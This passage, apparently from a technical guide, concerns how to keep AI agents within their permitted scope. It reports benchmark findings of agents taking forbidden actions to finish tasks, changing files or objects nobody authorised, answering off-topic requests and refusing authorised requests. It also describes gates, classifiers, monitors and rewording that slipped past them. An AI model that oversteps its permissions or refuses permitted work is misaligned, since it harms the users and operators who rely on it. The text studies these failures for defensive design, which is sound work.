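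An incomplete statement may even do harm. Many agents had stopped to ask what the environment's name meant, but with the added sentence they went ahead. When a second model reviewed each command, the number of runs with a wrong change rose from 10 to 25 out of 96. When the agent worked alone, the number hardly changed (15 and 14). The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts differ, but it suggests that clearing up one ambiguity can remove the agent's only reason to stop while another ambiguity remains.

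Scope statements probably help less in ordinary work than on AmPermBench. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the statement of permitted scope from 76 scenarios. With one model, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs, up from 0.0%, and two other models showed similar increases. In a larger set that also varied the wording, the files and other features, the effect for the first model was smaller, at 2.6 percentage points.

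### When the rule blocks the goal

An agent that knows a rule may still break it if the rule prevents it from finishing its task. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 30 computer-security tasks. In each one, a client asks the agent to retrieve a piece of information and forbids certain actions. The agent can get the information only by doing something forbidden, so the correct result is to report that it could not be retrieved within the rules.

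Eight models produced 2,160 runs. In 720 of these the agent had no restrictions, which showed how capable each model was. The other 1,440, or 180 per model, included the rule. Only a forbidden action could reveal the information, so the agent had broken the rule in the 227 runs where it handed the information in. A language model then read the remaining records and found another 331 violations, including 46 in which the agent had obtained the information but not handed it in. Agents broke the rule in 39% of the runs that included it.

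The share of runs without a violation, which Caldwell and colleagues call adherence, ranged from 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7% for Trinity Large Thinking. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because an expert who reviewed 100 of the records judged by the language model confirmed only 36 of the 50 violations it had reported and found none that it had missed. Trinity's score is also partly due to low capability. It completed only 12.2% of the tasks even without restrictions, so it may seldom have reached the boundary. Claude Opus 4.8 is a more useful comparison for Sonnet. It completed 81.1% of the tasks without restrictions, against Sonnet's 71.1%, and its adherence was about twice as high, at 70.0%.

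Caldwell and colleagues also wrote each rule both as a casual message and as a formal document with headings. Overall, the format made no significant difference.

Caldwell and colleagues regard these violation rates as an upper bound for work in which a permitted route to the goal exists. In ScopeBench, the agent must either fail or break the rule, whereas in most ordinary tasks an agent can succeed without breaking any rules and so has less reason to try. This argument from the test's design is sensible, but nobody has yet measured the difference. The tasks also looked like exercises, and they acknowledge that an agent that realises it is being tested might be more or less careful than usual.

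In Yang and colleagues' reruns, the agent had a permitted way to finish the job, which ScopeBench does not offer. Once the engineer had said that she meant her own files, the agent could delete all of them. This probably explains much of why there were no out-of-scope proposals in the 384 reruns but violations in 39% of the 1,440 ScopeBench runs, although the models and the kind of work also differed.

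Requests to the refund agent can be of either type. If the customer with two lamps says which one she means, the agent can refund it and finish the task, so a scope statement should work well. But the agent can give the customer whose order is 34 days old what she wants only by breaking the 30-day rule. Here the retailer should rely on the exact checks on the refund tool rather than on the agent to obey the rule. It should also count handing her over to staff as a proper way to finish.

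### Forms and default rules

The retailer could get the missing scope by having customers fill in a form before they reach the agent, choosing an order, an item and a remedy from menus. The owner of the cracked kettle could then select "replacement" instead of relying on the agent to interpret "sort it out".

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, suggest what such a form should contain. They varied how clearly a request specified the action, the object and the environment. An American standard for access control lists these three, along with who is asking, as things to know before granting permission. Across 2,208 prompts and five combinations of older models and products, how clearly the request identified the object mattered most. When the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs if the request named a unique object, but in only 8.6%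 if the request used a phrase such as "the old one".

The AmPermBench results support this. In Yang and colleagues' study, at most 3% of requests that named their objects led an agent to propose an out-of-scope action. For the vaguest requests, which gave a range of tickets without even saying "my", the figure was 31% for both Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. None of these studies tested a form with real users, who may choose the wrong item or give up. Listing objects also doesn't suit every task. An engineer with a hundred stale files would have to do most of the work herself to list them, so her form should ask for the owner, component and environment instead.

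A default rule requires less effort from the user. The company could let an agent change only objects that belong to the user unless she says otherwise. Anthropic's checker comes with more than twenty such rules, one of which covers shared resources and jobs that the agent did not create. The company needs a reliable record of who owns what, and the default will sometimes be wrong, as when a manager legitimately wants to delete the files of someone who has left. Ownership was only one of the three restrictions in Yang and colleagues' scope statements, so this default would not have stopped an agent from changing an engineer's own files in the wrong environment.

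In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) compared one-sentence standing rules, such as a ban on permanently deleting data, with versions that added examples of what the rule does and doesn't cover. The longer versions improved detection on all 23 models he compared, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false alarms on 21. One model, Jev 1.14, interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions with the short rules and 4.8% with the longer ones. The tool calls were synthetic, and Beno's company sells a checker that applies rules like these. His rules also describe general hazards, so the results support spelling out a default but don't show how often a default matches what a user wanted.

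A default about ownership works only if the model is told who is asking and what that person may do. *SudoBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of requests that look identical without that information, although only one in each pair is authorised. On tasks that depended on the caller's rights, stating those rights raised the share of pairs the models handled correctly from 4.9% to 51.8%. They still got almost half wrong, often by refusing an authorised request because the data sounded sensitive. The retailer's refund checker already compares the caller's rights in code, so the retailer does not need a model to do that.

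### Questions and plans

An agent that is unsure which lamp the customer means can ask her. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may also overstep less on the kinds of task that prompt a question. Another language model played the user, and it was more dependable than real users are because it always had the limits and refused any proposal outside them.

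Qu and colleagues found a larger difference between products. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also completed about as many tasks as the others, though the researchers left out its runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways, so stopping to ask may not explain the whole difference.

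This method's main weakness is that the agent has to notice that something is missing. The agents Ji and colleagues tested asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. The same model asked in 31.8% of runs in one product and 10.5% in another. Agents asked more often as the object became less clear, but they asked hardly more often when a request affected a shared live system than when its effects were limited.

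Software can take over part of this decision. If the customer writes "the lamp" and the order contains two, a program can count the matching items and require the agent to ask which one the customer means before refunding anything. The customer then has one more message to answer and waits longer for the refund. A coding agent that works through the night would have to wait until morning for an answer, so it should ask before its user leaves.

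Alternatively, the agent can propose a plan and wait for approval. Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its individual permission requests. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their usual prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of testers who stopped the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

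These are a vendor's figures in support of its own product. A user may also reject a plan because she dislikes the design, so the 39% doesn't show how often people catch an agent going too far. The figures do support asking for approval once, at the start, instead of fifty times. But the plan has to name the objects. The engineer will approve a plan to "delete the stale files for these tickets", and the agent will still not know whose files she meant. If the plan lists 40 files with their owners, she has to read 40 lines, but she may spot a colleague's name.

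### Turning the request into a contract

Wang, Zhu and colleagues propose a more formal method, the intent contract. The planning agent has no tools. For each step, it writes a short contract that names the objects, describes the change and quotes the user's words. Ordinary code checks that the quotation is genuine. A second, smaller model then compares the contract with what the user wrote and writes the tool call for whatever part it considers authorised.

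On the original 96 tasks, contracts did not clearly reduce unauthorised changes. These occurred in 10 runs with contracts, 10 when the smaller model reviewed ordinary commands, and 15 when the stronger model worked alone. The difference could be due to chance. The median run took 179 seconds with contracts and 25 without. Contracts could not help when the user gave exact identifiers, because no set-up changed a wrong object in those cases.

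They failed on the vaguer requests because the smaller model had no access to the system. A contract might name two jobs and correctly quote the user's phrase "my stale jobs", but the model could not check whose jobs they were. When Wang and colleagues told it to decline whenever it was unsure, the results hardly changed, presumably because nothing in the contract looked doubtful.

Contracts did have two advantages. Contracts written beforehand named all 56 objects that the agents changed, so an auditor could find the wrong ones by comparing the contracts with the user's request. Contracts also worked better when permitted and unrequested work were mixed. In a separate test, the researchers added an extra job to the planner's copy of the request. With contracts, the smaller model left out the extra job and completed the user's own task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for a reviewer that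 could only accept or refuse a whole command.

The retailer could keep the contract and change who checks it. The refund agent would write "refund £30 for the brass lamp in order 7714", and code would check that the order contains a brass lamp at that price. The customer would then see the same line with a button to confirm it, because only she knows which lamp she meant. Reading the line would take her a few seconds.

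## Recognising requests that fall outside the domain

A confirmation button does not help when a customer asks for something the retailer never approved the agent to handle, such as advice on whether her scorched kettle is safe to use. The retailer needs a check that compares her request with the operational design domain before the agent acts. The check accepts the request, refuses it or reroutes it to staff or another agent.

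Company chatbots often lack an effective check of this kind. In March 2026, according to Gizmodo, developers noticed that Pepper, which takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer complex coding questions and write programs. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that suppliers struggle to keep such bots on topic and that one supplier, Sierra, apologised to the clothing company Gap.

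A far out-of-domain request has nothing to do with the business, such as a coding question sent to a restaurant's agent. A near out-of-domain request shares its subject and most of its words with permitted ones. Examples are the kettle question and a request for a refund on a gift that came from another shop. Answering a near request can do harm even when the answer is right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that should only answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer may breach regulations or professional norms.

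### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest method is to let the agent decide whether to answer. The retailer lists the permitted and forbidden topics in the system prompt, along with a standard reply for everything else and a few examples. The agent reads the prompt before the customer's message.

This needs no extra software, and the retailer can express a distinction such as "refunds but not safety advice" in plain words. But the agent returns an answer rather than a score, so the retailer has no threshold to adjust and can only make the agent stricter by rewording the prompt and testing again.

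How well the method works depends heavily on the model. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four older open models that read images and text. On one set of science questions, none of the models refused more than 3% of the questions their instructions excluded.

### A separate classifier

A classifier is a model that only assigns labels. Here, it labels every new message as inside or outside the domain before the agent receives it. Its developers train it on messages they have collected and labelled the same way.

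Chatbot developers were recognising out-of-scope requests before the current language models existed. In 2019, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues published the dataset now known as CLINC150 in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents, or kinds of request, and 1,200 messages that match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They tried three designs: adding "out of scope" as a 151st label, rejecting messages when the classifier was unsure, and using one classifier for the boundary and another for the intent. The best classifiers correctly identified the intent of about 96% of in-scope messages, but no design caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

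Even collecting out-of-scope messages was difficult. When Larson and colleagues asked people for them, only about 69% of the messages they received were out of scope.

A company can now give a general language model the written domain and ask whether a request falls inside it, without training the model first. The model still needs the right information. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and Dawson (2026) collected 4,897 tool calls by agents doing security tests for clients, of which 7.7% went outside what the client had allowed. Models that judged the calls without seeing the user's request missed nearly all the violations. The retailer's classifier likewise needs the earlier messages in a conversation, because it can't tell what a question like "Is it safe?" refers to without them.

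Professional security testers labelled those calls, and their agreement with one another corresponds to an F1 score of 0.78. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of violations that a judge finds and the share of its alarms that are correct. If experts differ this much, part of a classifier's measured error is disagreement about where the boundary lies.

An off-the-shelf safety classifier is a poor substitute for one that fits the domain. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content. The classifier flagged 85% of a set of selected violations and wrongly blocked 9% of permitted cases. It caught only 54% of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, with a false-block rate of 10%. The paper points out that a classifier is useful only if it can detect the particular violations the company cares about. A filter for harmful content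 would not block a customer's out-of-domain question about a kettle, because the question is harmless.

### Distance from known examples

Another method needs examples of permitted requests but few or none of forbidden ones. It rejects any message that is too unlike the permitted examples. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, do this in four steps:

1. A small language model turns each example into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists.
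2. Software sorts the examples of each intent into two clusters and calculates the centre of each. Two clusters allow for customers who ask for the same thing in very different words.
3. Each cluster gets a radius, r = μ + λσ. Here μ is the average distance of the cluster's examples from its centre, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and λ is a number that sets how generous the boundary is.
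4. For a new message, the software divides its distance from each centre by that cluster's radius. It accepts the message if the smallest result is 1 or less.

Suppose the examples in one refund cluster lie 10 units from the centre on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 1, the radius is 12. The software accepts a message 9 units away, which scores 0.75. It rejects a message 15 units away, which scores 1.25, unless that message falls inside another cluster.

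After this gate, a second model sorts accepted messages by subject, then a third identifies the exact intent of each. A company with several agents could use the same arrangement to reroute requests.

Xu and colleagues set λ at 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for two other datasets. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's own examples would lie outside its radius at λ = 0.5 and 16% at λ = 1, though some of those would fall inside a neighbouring cluster. That may be acceptable in a test where up to three quarters of the intents are out of scope, but it would not suit a retailer where 98% of requests are permitted.

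The method also did worse as the domain grew. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, its F1 score for out-of-scope messages fell from 94% when a quarter of the topics were permitted to 76% when three quarters were. Xu and colleagues attribute this to permitted topics having less space between them when there are more of them. Part of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated, because out-of-scope messages also became rarer, which makes false alarms lower the score more.

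### Signals from the model's internal activity

Before a language model replies, it turns the message into numbers and revises them layer by layer. Software can check these numbers for signs that the message falls outside the domain. To read them, the company has to run the model itself or get special access, because the usual connection to a closed model returns only its output.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple gate for recognising out-of-domain messages. The method fits a linear formula to each layer of the model, using permitted messages and a sample of out-of-domain ones, and keeps the layer that best separates the two. The gate adds about 1.5% to the time the model takes to read a message.

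*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method that recognises out-of-domain requests using only examples of permitted ones. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a layer's activity into a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one message. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as company earnings.

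One method averages the features over all the words in each message, discards those that are common in any text and keeps the ten strongest in each layer. It then estimates a probability for each pair of features in adjacent layers by counting how often they occur together in the permitted examples. A new message's score is the average of −log p over its pairs, so improbable pairs raise the score. The value of −log p is 2.3 for a pair with probability 1 in 10 and 6.9 for one with probability 1 in 1,000.

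The method was tested on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model from 2024. With newsgroup posts as the domain, a film review scored higher than a permitted post 92% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. But a threshold that caught 95% of the reviews would also have blocked 62% of the permitted posts on the smaller model and 34% on the larger. An older method, which compares the model with a copy trained further on the domain, would have blocked less than 2%.

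The new method did better than the older one at separating one kind of news story from another, but it did poorly on the CLINC150 dataset. Catching 95% of the out-of-scope messages there meant blocking 83% of the permitted ones on the smaller model and 48% on the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features are too coarse to separate the dataset's 150 intents, so different requests have similar representations in the model. The same might be true of a request for a refund and a question about one.

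Some of the method's decisions that were counted as errors were arguably correct. With business news as the domain, it accepted a story about Intel's higher profits that the dataset had labelled as science and technology. It did so because of features that concern earnings and trade. An engineer can use these features to decide whether to correct the gate or the definition of the domain.

Software can also make a model refuse by changing its internal activity. In *Steering to Say No*, this raised refusals of out-of-scope questions from 0% to 95%, but also raised refusals of permitted questions from 0% to 97%. Adding a mechanism that leaves permitted questions alone reduced refusals of those questions to 0.5%. A method that produces refusals therefore still needs a reliable way to recognise which questions fall within the domain.

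### Setting the threshold

Several of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the value above which the gate rejects a message. Li and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets this value from permitted messages alone. The retailer takes M permitted messages that it did not use to build the gate, scores them, and places the threshold so that only a small share ε scores higher. The chance that the gate blocks a future permitted message is then at most

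ε + 1/(M + 1)

With 999 messages and ε = 1%, about ten of them score above the threshold, and the bound is 1.1%. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, provided that future permitted messages resemble the calibration sample. It is an average over all permitted messages, so if few of the 999 are in Polish, the gate could block far more than 1.1% of permitted messages in Polish. Shaheen and Mendelson warn of such uneven errors and advise calibrating on representative traffic.

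Calibration limits the false-block rate but does not guarantee any limit on the miss rate. The table shows the results in SCOPE when Li and colleagues set ε at 5%. The linear gate is the formula described above, and the distance gate measures how far the model's internal activity for a message is from its activity for permitted examples.

| Domain | Messages tested | Correct decision | Rejected by linear gate | Rejected by distance gate |
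|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from translation data | Reject | 100% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | Reject | 94% | 92% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | Reject | 4% | 18% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | Permitted requests, reworded | Accept | 13% | 100% |
| Film reviews | New film reviews | Accept | 6% | 5% |

The linear gate did no better than chance on near requests, since it rejected 4% of the forbidden messages when allowed to block 5% of permitted ones by mistake. The distance gate rejected every permitted request that another language model had reworded, but only 18% of the forbidden ones. It apparently detected unfamiliar style more than unfamiliar purpose. A retailer using such a gate might turn away a customer because she had an AI assistant write her complaint.

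Elsewhere in the paper, the linear gate catches 94% of out-of-domain messages from the same banking dataset, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a retailer cannot infer the miss rate from the calibration and has to measure it on out-of-domain messages, including ones close to the domain.

The retailer can also choose a threshold by comparing costs. Suppose a missed request costs £48 on average and a false block costs £2 in staff time. If p is the chance that a message is out of domain, blocking it is cheaper when 48p is more than 2(1 − p), which means p is above 4%. To use this rule, the retailer needs enough labelled messages to convert the gate's scores into probabilities.

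### OffTopicEval

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, September 2025) is the largest test of instructions in the system prompt. It covered 21 agents with specific purposes, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each agent's prompt set out its role, what it should and should not answer, and a standard refusal. The test ran the agents on 20 open models and later on six closed ones.

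Each agent received 50 permitted questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. Each also received 3,351 plainly off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A language model then reworded the off-topic questions to look like the agent's normal business while keeping the underlying question. With Chinese and Hindi versions, the full test has more than 220,000 items.

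The score is the harmonic mean of the share of permitted questions that the agent accepts and the average share of off-topic questions that it refuses. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 99.32% of the permitted questions in English. It refused 80.42% of the plain off-topic questions and 35.82% of the reworded ones, an average of 58.12%. Its score is therefore

2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

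An ordinary average would give 78.72. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance, so an agent that accepts everything scores zero. The table shows English results for some of the models.

| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% | 73.33 |
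| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |

The paper's introduction gives the failure rate of three large open models as 12.24% on plain questions and 70.72% on reworded ones. But according to the results table, 70.72 is the increase in percentage points, and the models failed on 82.96% of the reworded questions.

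Lei and colleagues found mixed results for reasoning before answering, though they conclude that it makes models easier to mislead. Versions of Qwen-3 that reason scored lower than the ordinary versions at five of seven sizes and higher at the other two. At 30 billion parameters, the reasoning version scored 88.64, the highest of any open model in English, compared with 65.10 for the ordinary version.

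An agent that accepts one out-of-domain request can also become more likely to accept others later in the conversation. Lei and colleagues tested a human resources agent by first sending a reworded question that the model had previously accepted, then asking other questions. Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% on plain questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% on reworded ones. The other four models' refusal rates on reworded questions fell by between 25 and 64 percentage points, but two of these models still refused about 99% of the plain questions. A separate classifier that receives only the customer's messages, not the agent's replies, could avoid this problem because it would have no earlier mistake to follow.

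Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each user's message. A reminder to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt raised Llama 3.3's score from 53.92 to 94.99, with almost no drop in its acceptance of permitted questions. But the same reminder lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score from 79.90 to 71.44, because the model accepted only 56.57% of permitted questions, down from 96.67%. A reminder to restate the question in its shortest form before responding raised Flash-Lite to 83.57 but lowered Gemma 3 27B from 63.92 to 57.50. Either reminder raised GPT-5 to about 92. The retailer would therefore have to test a reminder on its own model and in each language it serves.

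The makers of the closed models have since replaced them, so these scores show how models performed in 2025. The most capable models in *ScopeBench* differed widely in obedience, which suggests that newer models are not necessarily more obedient.

### What the exam questions leave out

If the refund agent answers an algebra question, it costs the retailer a fraction of a penny in computing. Lei and colleagues argue that the answer still matters, because an agent that answers a harmless forbidden question has lost control and may break more important rules too. This is partly plausible, since the agent has to follow the same system prompt in both cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused only 7.90% of the plain questions, is a poor choice for any agent that relies on its prompt.

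A high score is much weaker evidence. Lei and colleagues regard it as necessary but not sufficient, and describe further rewording that got past leading models. A reworded exam question may look like business, but it is still algebra and so still a far request. When a customer wants a refund for a gift from another shop, the request is not disguised, and the agent must notice that the retailer never sold the item. A system can be much better at catching far requests than near ones, as SCOPE's gates were, catching 100% of far requests and 4% or 18% of near ones.

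The permitted questions in OffTopicEval are also unusually clear, because Lei and colleagues kept only those that all three checkers placed inside the domain. This removed the borderline cases that an agent is most likely to refuse by mistake. The multiple-choice format may also make many of the plain off-topic questions easy to recognise.

The retailer therefore needs its own test of requests near the edge of the domain. It could pair each permitted request with a similar one that differs in one respect, such as a refund request for a kettle bought from this shop and one for the same kettle bought from another. Two members of staff should separately label each request as inside or outside the domain, then discuss any disagreement, which may show that the domain is unclear.

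The test should focus on requests the agent could mishandle without calling a tool. The refund tool can't pay for the gift, because there is no order to refund. But the agent might still promise the customer her money back or tell her that a scorched kettle is safe. The entrance check may be the only protection against those errors.

### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate gate produces many false alarms when out-of-domain requests are rare. Suppose 2% of requests are out-of-domain, and the gate blocks 95% of them but also blocks 1% of in-domain requests. Of 10,000 requests, 200 are out-of-domain, and the gate blocks 190 of them. It also blocks 98 of the 9,800 in-domain requests, so 98 of its 288 alarms, or 34%, are false.

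In general, if q is the out-of-domain share, d the detection rate and f the false-block rate, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − q)·f / [(1 − q)·f + q·d]

The table applies this formula to other gates, again with 10,000 requests and q = 2%. The last two rows use error rates from the tests above, on the assumption that they would carry over to the retailer.

| Gate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share false |
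|---|---|---|---|
| d = 95%, f = 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| d = 99%, f = 1% | 198 | 98 | 33% |
| d = 95%, f = 0.5% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| d = 85%, f = 9% (Llama Guard 3 on selected violations) | 170 | 882 | 84% |
| d = 18%, f = 5% (SCOPE's distance gate on near requests) | 36 | 490 | 93% |

Halving the false-block rate reduces the share of false alarms from 34% to 21%, while better detection hardly changes it. Detection still determines how many requests get through, which is what matters in the formula for total risk.

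A single detection rate can hide which requests the gate misses. Suppose that 150 of the 200 out-of-domain requests are far and 50 are near. If the gate stops all the far requests but only 18% of the near ones, it detects 159 of 200, or about 80%. All 41 missed requests are near ones, where a mistake usually does more harm. The retailer should therefore measure detection separately for near and far requests.

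False alarms also affect what the gate should do with a rejected message. If it refused every one, it would tell 98 customers in the first example that the retailer couldn't help with requests the retailer had approved the agent to handle. With two thresholds, the gate could refuse only the messages with the most extreme scores, such as the algebra question, and send those in between to staff. The design of the fallback has to account for how many staff this takes.

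## Detecting drift and unwritten gaps in the domain

Checking requests one at a time cannot reveal a change in the mix of requests. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's requests concern orders that customers paid for partly by gift card, and the retailer's tests include almost none of these orders. After Christmas, their share rises to 4%. The entrance gate and the refund rules correctly let these requests through, because each one lies inside the operational design domain. But if the agent causes harm in 50 of every 10,000 gift-card requests and in 0.5 of every 10,000 others, its in-domain failure rate rises from about 1.0 to 2.5 in 10,000, although the person who accepted the risk agreed only to the lower rate.

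This is an example of drift, a gradual change in requests, surroundings or the model that makes earlier test results less representative. (A later section covers which changes need a new approval.)

### Where drift comes from

Customers' requests may change, for example with the season or a new product. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured such changes in WildChat, a collection of about a million messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The paper divided the English messages into 12 periods and compared them using MAUVE, a similarity score that approaches 1 when two sets of text are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average, while samples from different periods scored 0.54. Later messages tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions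 about format.

They also trained small models on earlier messages and compared their answers with those of models whose training data included the later period. The models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on one group of users and tested on another, such as early occasional users and late frequent ones, lost 87% and won 2%, even though messages from different groups were slightly more alike (0.61) than messages from different periods. Part of this difference in results is probably because the models compared over time shared some training months. Even so, changes in wording seem to predict loss of performance poorly, so the retailer has to test the agent on the new requests.

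The systems and policies around the agent can also change. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the refund rule. The requests look the same as before and every refund passes the checker, but some refunds now break the policy. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes keeping limits that change often, or that several agents share, in a separate "operating envelope" with its own version number. The retailer could then update the returns period in one place and record which version applied to each refund.

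The agent may also change. If the supplier updates the model or the retailer edits the prompt, the same request can lead to different behaviour.

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish environmental drift, in which the conditions of use move away from the certified domain, from generative drift, in which the randomness of a language model produces plans nobody has seen before. Changes in customers, systems and policies are environmental. Generative drift can occur without an update because an unchanged model may answer an ordinary refund request with a new sequence of tool calls. A new model version fits neither term well. The retailer can test its own prompt edits before they go live, but it can watch for generative drift only while the agent runs.

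### What to measure

The most direct measurement compares recent requests with the approval sample, the requests that supported the original risk estimate. Microsoft makes a similar comparison for an assistant in its office software, which serves hundreds of millions of people. Its engineers are not allowed to read users' messages, so a language model inside a protected system labels each session on 17 dimensions, such as intent, tone and subject (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*). Software records another four, including language and word count. Only these labels leave the protected system.

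For each dimension, the software calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance d between the mix of labels in real use and the mix in a test set. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that have no label in common. It then converts d into an alignment score:

alignment = 1 − d / d_chance

Here d_chance is the average distance after the software randomly shuffles the test set's shares among the labels. A score of 1 means the two mixes are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to real use than chance. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat one another.

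An older, hand-made set of tests for creating Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of real use in April 2026. Levit and colleagues then generated a new set from that week's labels, so its score of 0.917 is unsurprising. More importantly, the assistant's average mark for accuracy was 4.29 out of 5 on the old tests and 3.71 on the new ones. The old tests probably overstated the assistant's accuracy in real use, although the generated requests may differ from real ones in ways that the labels don't record.

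Fixed labels can miss a topic nobody anticipated. To find one, software can cluster messages by meaning and look for clusters with many recent messages but few from the approval sample. Levit and colleagues mention Clio, a system that clusters millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. If the news reports that a hairdryer caught fire, the retailer might find a new cluster of messages from customers asking whether theirs is safe. The cluster would also show that the entrance gate was missing some out-of-domain requests.

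The retailer can count the agent's actions without interpreting any messages. It might track the share of conversations that end in a refund, a refusal or a handover to staff, and the share of tool calls that the checker blocks. These counts are exact, but a change in them can have several explanations. Handovers may rise because customers bring harder cases, the payment service is slow or a new model is more cautious.

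To narrow down the cause, the retailer can run the same 500 test requests every night on a copy of the agent with saved order data. The requests and data stay constant, so a change in the results probably comes from the model, the prompt or the tools. Agents also vary from run to run, so the retailer should first repeat the tests several times to measure the normal variation.

| What changed | Mix of requests | Mix of actions | Fixed tests with saved data |
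|---|---|---|---|
| What customers ask for | Changes | Often changes | Stay the same |
| A connected system | Usually stays the same | Often changes | Usually stay the same |
| The returns policy, but not the rule | May stay the same | May stay the same | Stay the same |
| The model or prompt | Stays the same at first | Often changes | Change if they cover the affected behaviour |

The returns policy row shows why statistics are not enough to detect drift. If the shorter returns period does not affect what customers write, the agent will keep paying the same refunds and passing the same tests. The retailer can find this error by comparing the policy version in force with the version named in the domain.

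### How many requests it takes to notice a change

The retailer can test for the rise in gift-card requests by counting them in a batch. Let p₀ be the old share, 1%, and p₁ the new one, 4%. The approximate number of requests it needs is

n = [z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The values z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution and depend on how sure the retailer wants to be. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting the rise, both are 1.645, and n is about 263. An exact calculation gives 261 requests, with an alarm if six or more concern gift-card orders. That many will turn up in 4.9% of batches if the share is still 1%, and in 95.1% if it has risen to 4%.

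A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for continuous monitoring, because a retailer that follows 20 categories with steady shares would expect about one false alarm in every round of batches. To get the rate below 1 in 1,000 and still detect the rise 95% of the time, it needs batches of 513 requests and an alarm when a category reaches 14. Collecting that many requests takes about half a day at 1,000 requests a day, but almost four weeks at 20 a day.

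Smaller changes take much longer to detect. At the original confidence levels, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 5,300 requests. The calculation treats the old share as known, although it is an estimate from the approval sample. If that sample contained 1,000 requests, 10 of them about gift-card orders, the true share could plausibly have been from 0.5% to 1.8%.

The retailer records which payments are by gift card, so it can count these requests without error. It would have to estimate the number of questions about product safety, for example. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of such questions but also mislabels 5% of other messages as safety questions. When the true share rises from 1% to 4%, the measured share rises from 5.9% to 8.4%, and the retailer needs about 1,100 requests instead of 263 to detect the change. If the way customers write also changes, the classifier's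 error rates may change too, and the measured rise may be misleading.

The retailer should also count the categories that matter most for risk separately, because they may be too rare to change the overall distance much. For example, if gift-card requests rise from 1% to 4% of all requests and the other categories keep their relative shares, the Jensen–Shannon distance is only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

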